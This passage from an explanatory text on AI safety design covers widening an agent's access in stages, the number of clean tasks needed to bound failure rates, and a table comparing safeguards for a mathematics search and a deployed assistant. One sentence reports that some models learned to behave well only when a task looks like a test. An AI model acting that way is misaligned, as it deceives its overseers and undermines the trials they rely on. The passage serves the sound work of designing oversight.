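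If a policy stays in use, designers have to widen its access gradually, based on how it has behaved so far. A coding agent might begin in an isolated copy of a system, then propose changes for a person to approve, then make changes that people can easily undo. Each stage limits the damage an undiscovered fault can do and gives designers a record to examine before they widen access again.

An agent must complete many tasks without a serious failure to show that such failures are rare. If it completes n independent tasks without one, its true rate of serious failures is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). A clean record of 300 tasks therefore supports a rate below 1%, and about 30,000 clean tasks are needed to support a rate below one in 10,000.

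Those figures also apply only if later tasks resemble earlier ones, but wider access creates new situations. An agent that has never had permission to send emails has no record of using it well. Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that staying close to familiar behaviour offers the least protection in such situations. A model may also behave well only when a task looks like a test, as some of IBM Research's models learned to do. Each new permission therefore needs its own trial and should be quick to withdraw.

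### A mathematics search and a deployed assistant

The same measures do very different amounts of work in these two uses.

| Measure | Mathematics search | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the model can produce | Allow only objects the verifier can check exactly | Withhold dangerous tools and permissions |
| Score invalid attempts zero | Usually enough, if the verifier is sound | Too late for actions with real effects |
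| Pay for variety among correct answers | Helps if there are many routes to a solution | Helps if a verifier can recognise correct answers |
| Set β with a KL limit | Keeps small improvements useful | Does not protect people who get one answer |
| Use a quantilizer | The bound is usually empty | Useful at a moderate q, with a trustworthy base |
| Limit harm separately | Little to limit beyond computing costs | Essential |
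| Discard the explorer | Yes, and keep the result | Yes, if a different model serves users |
| Use a second scorer | Check one result thoroughly | Test repeatedly on fresh tasks |
| Widen access in stages | Rarely necessary | Necessary for every new permission |

For the mathematics search, designers should put most of their effort into the verifier and into isolating the program that runs the attempts. They can then make the objective as risk-seeking as is useful for the search. They have to check only one final result, so they can spend days on it.

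Even at a failure rate of one in 10,000, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would fail 100 times a day, and nobody can spend days checking each answer. Its designers should train it for average reward with a separate limit on harm, and leave the risk-seeking search to another model. If a user needs a new algorithm, the assistant can start a search in an isolated environment and return the program that passes the tests. The user benefits from the rare success without relying on a model whose training objective tolerated thousands of failures.
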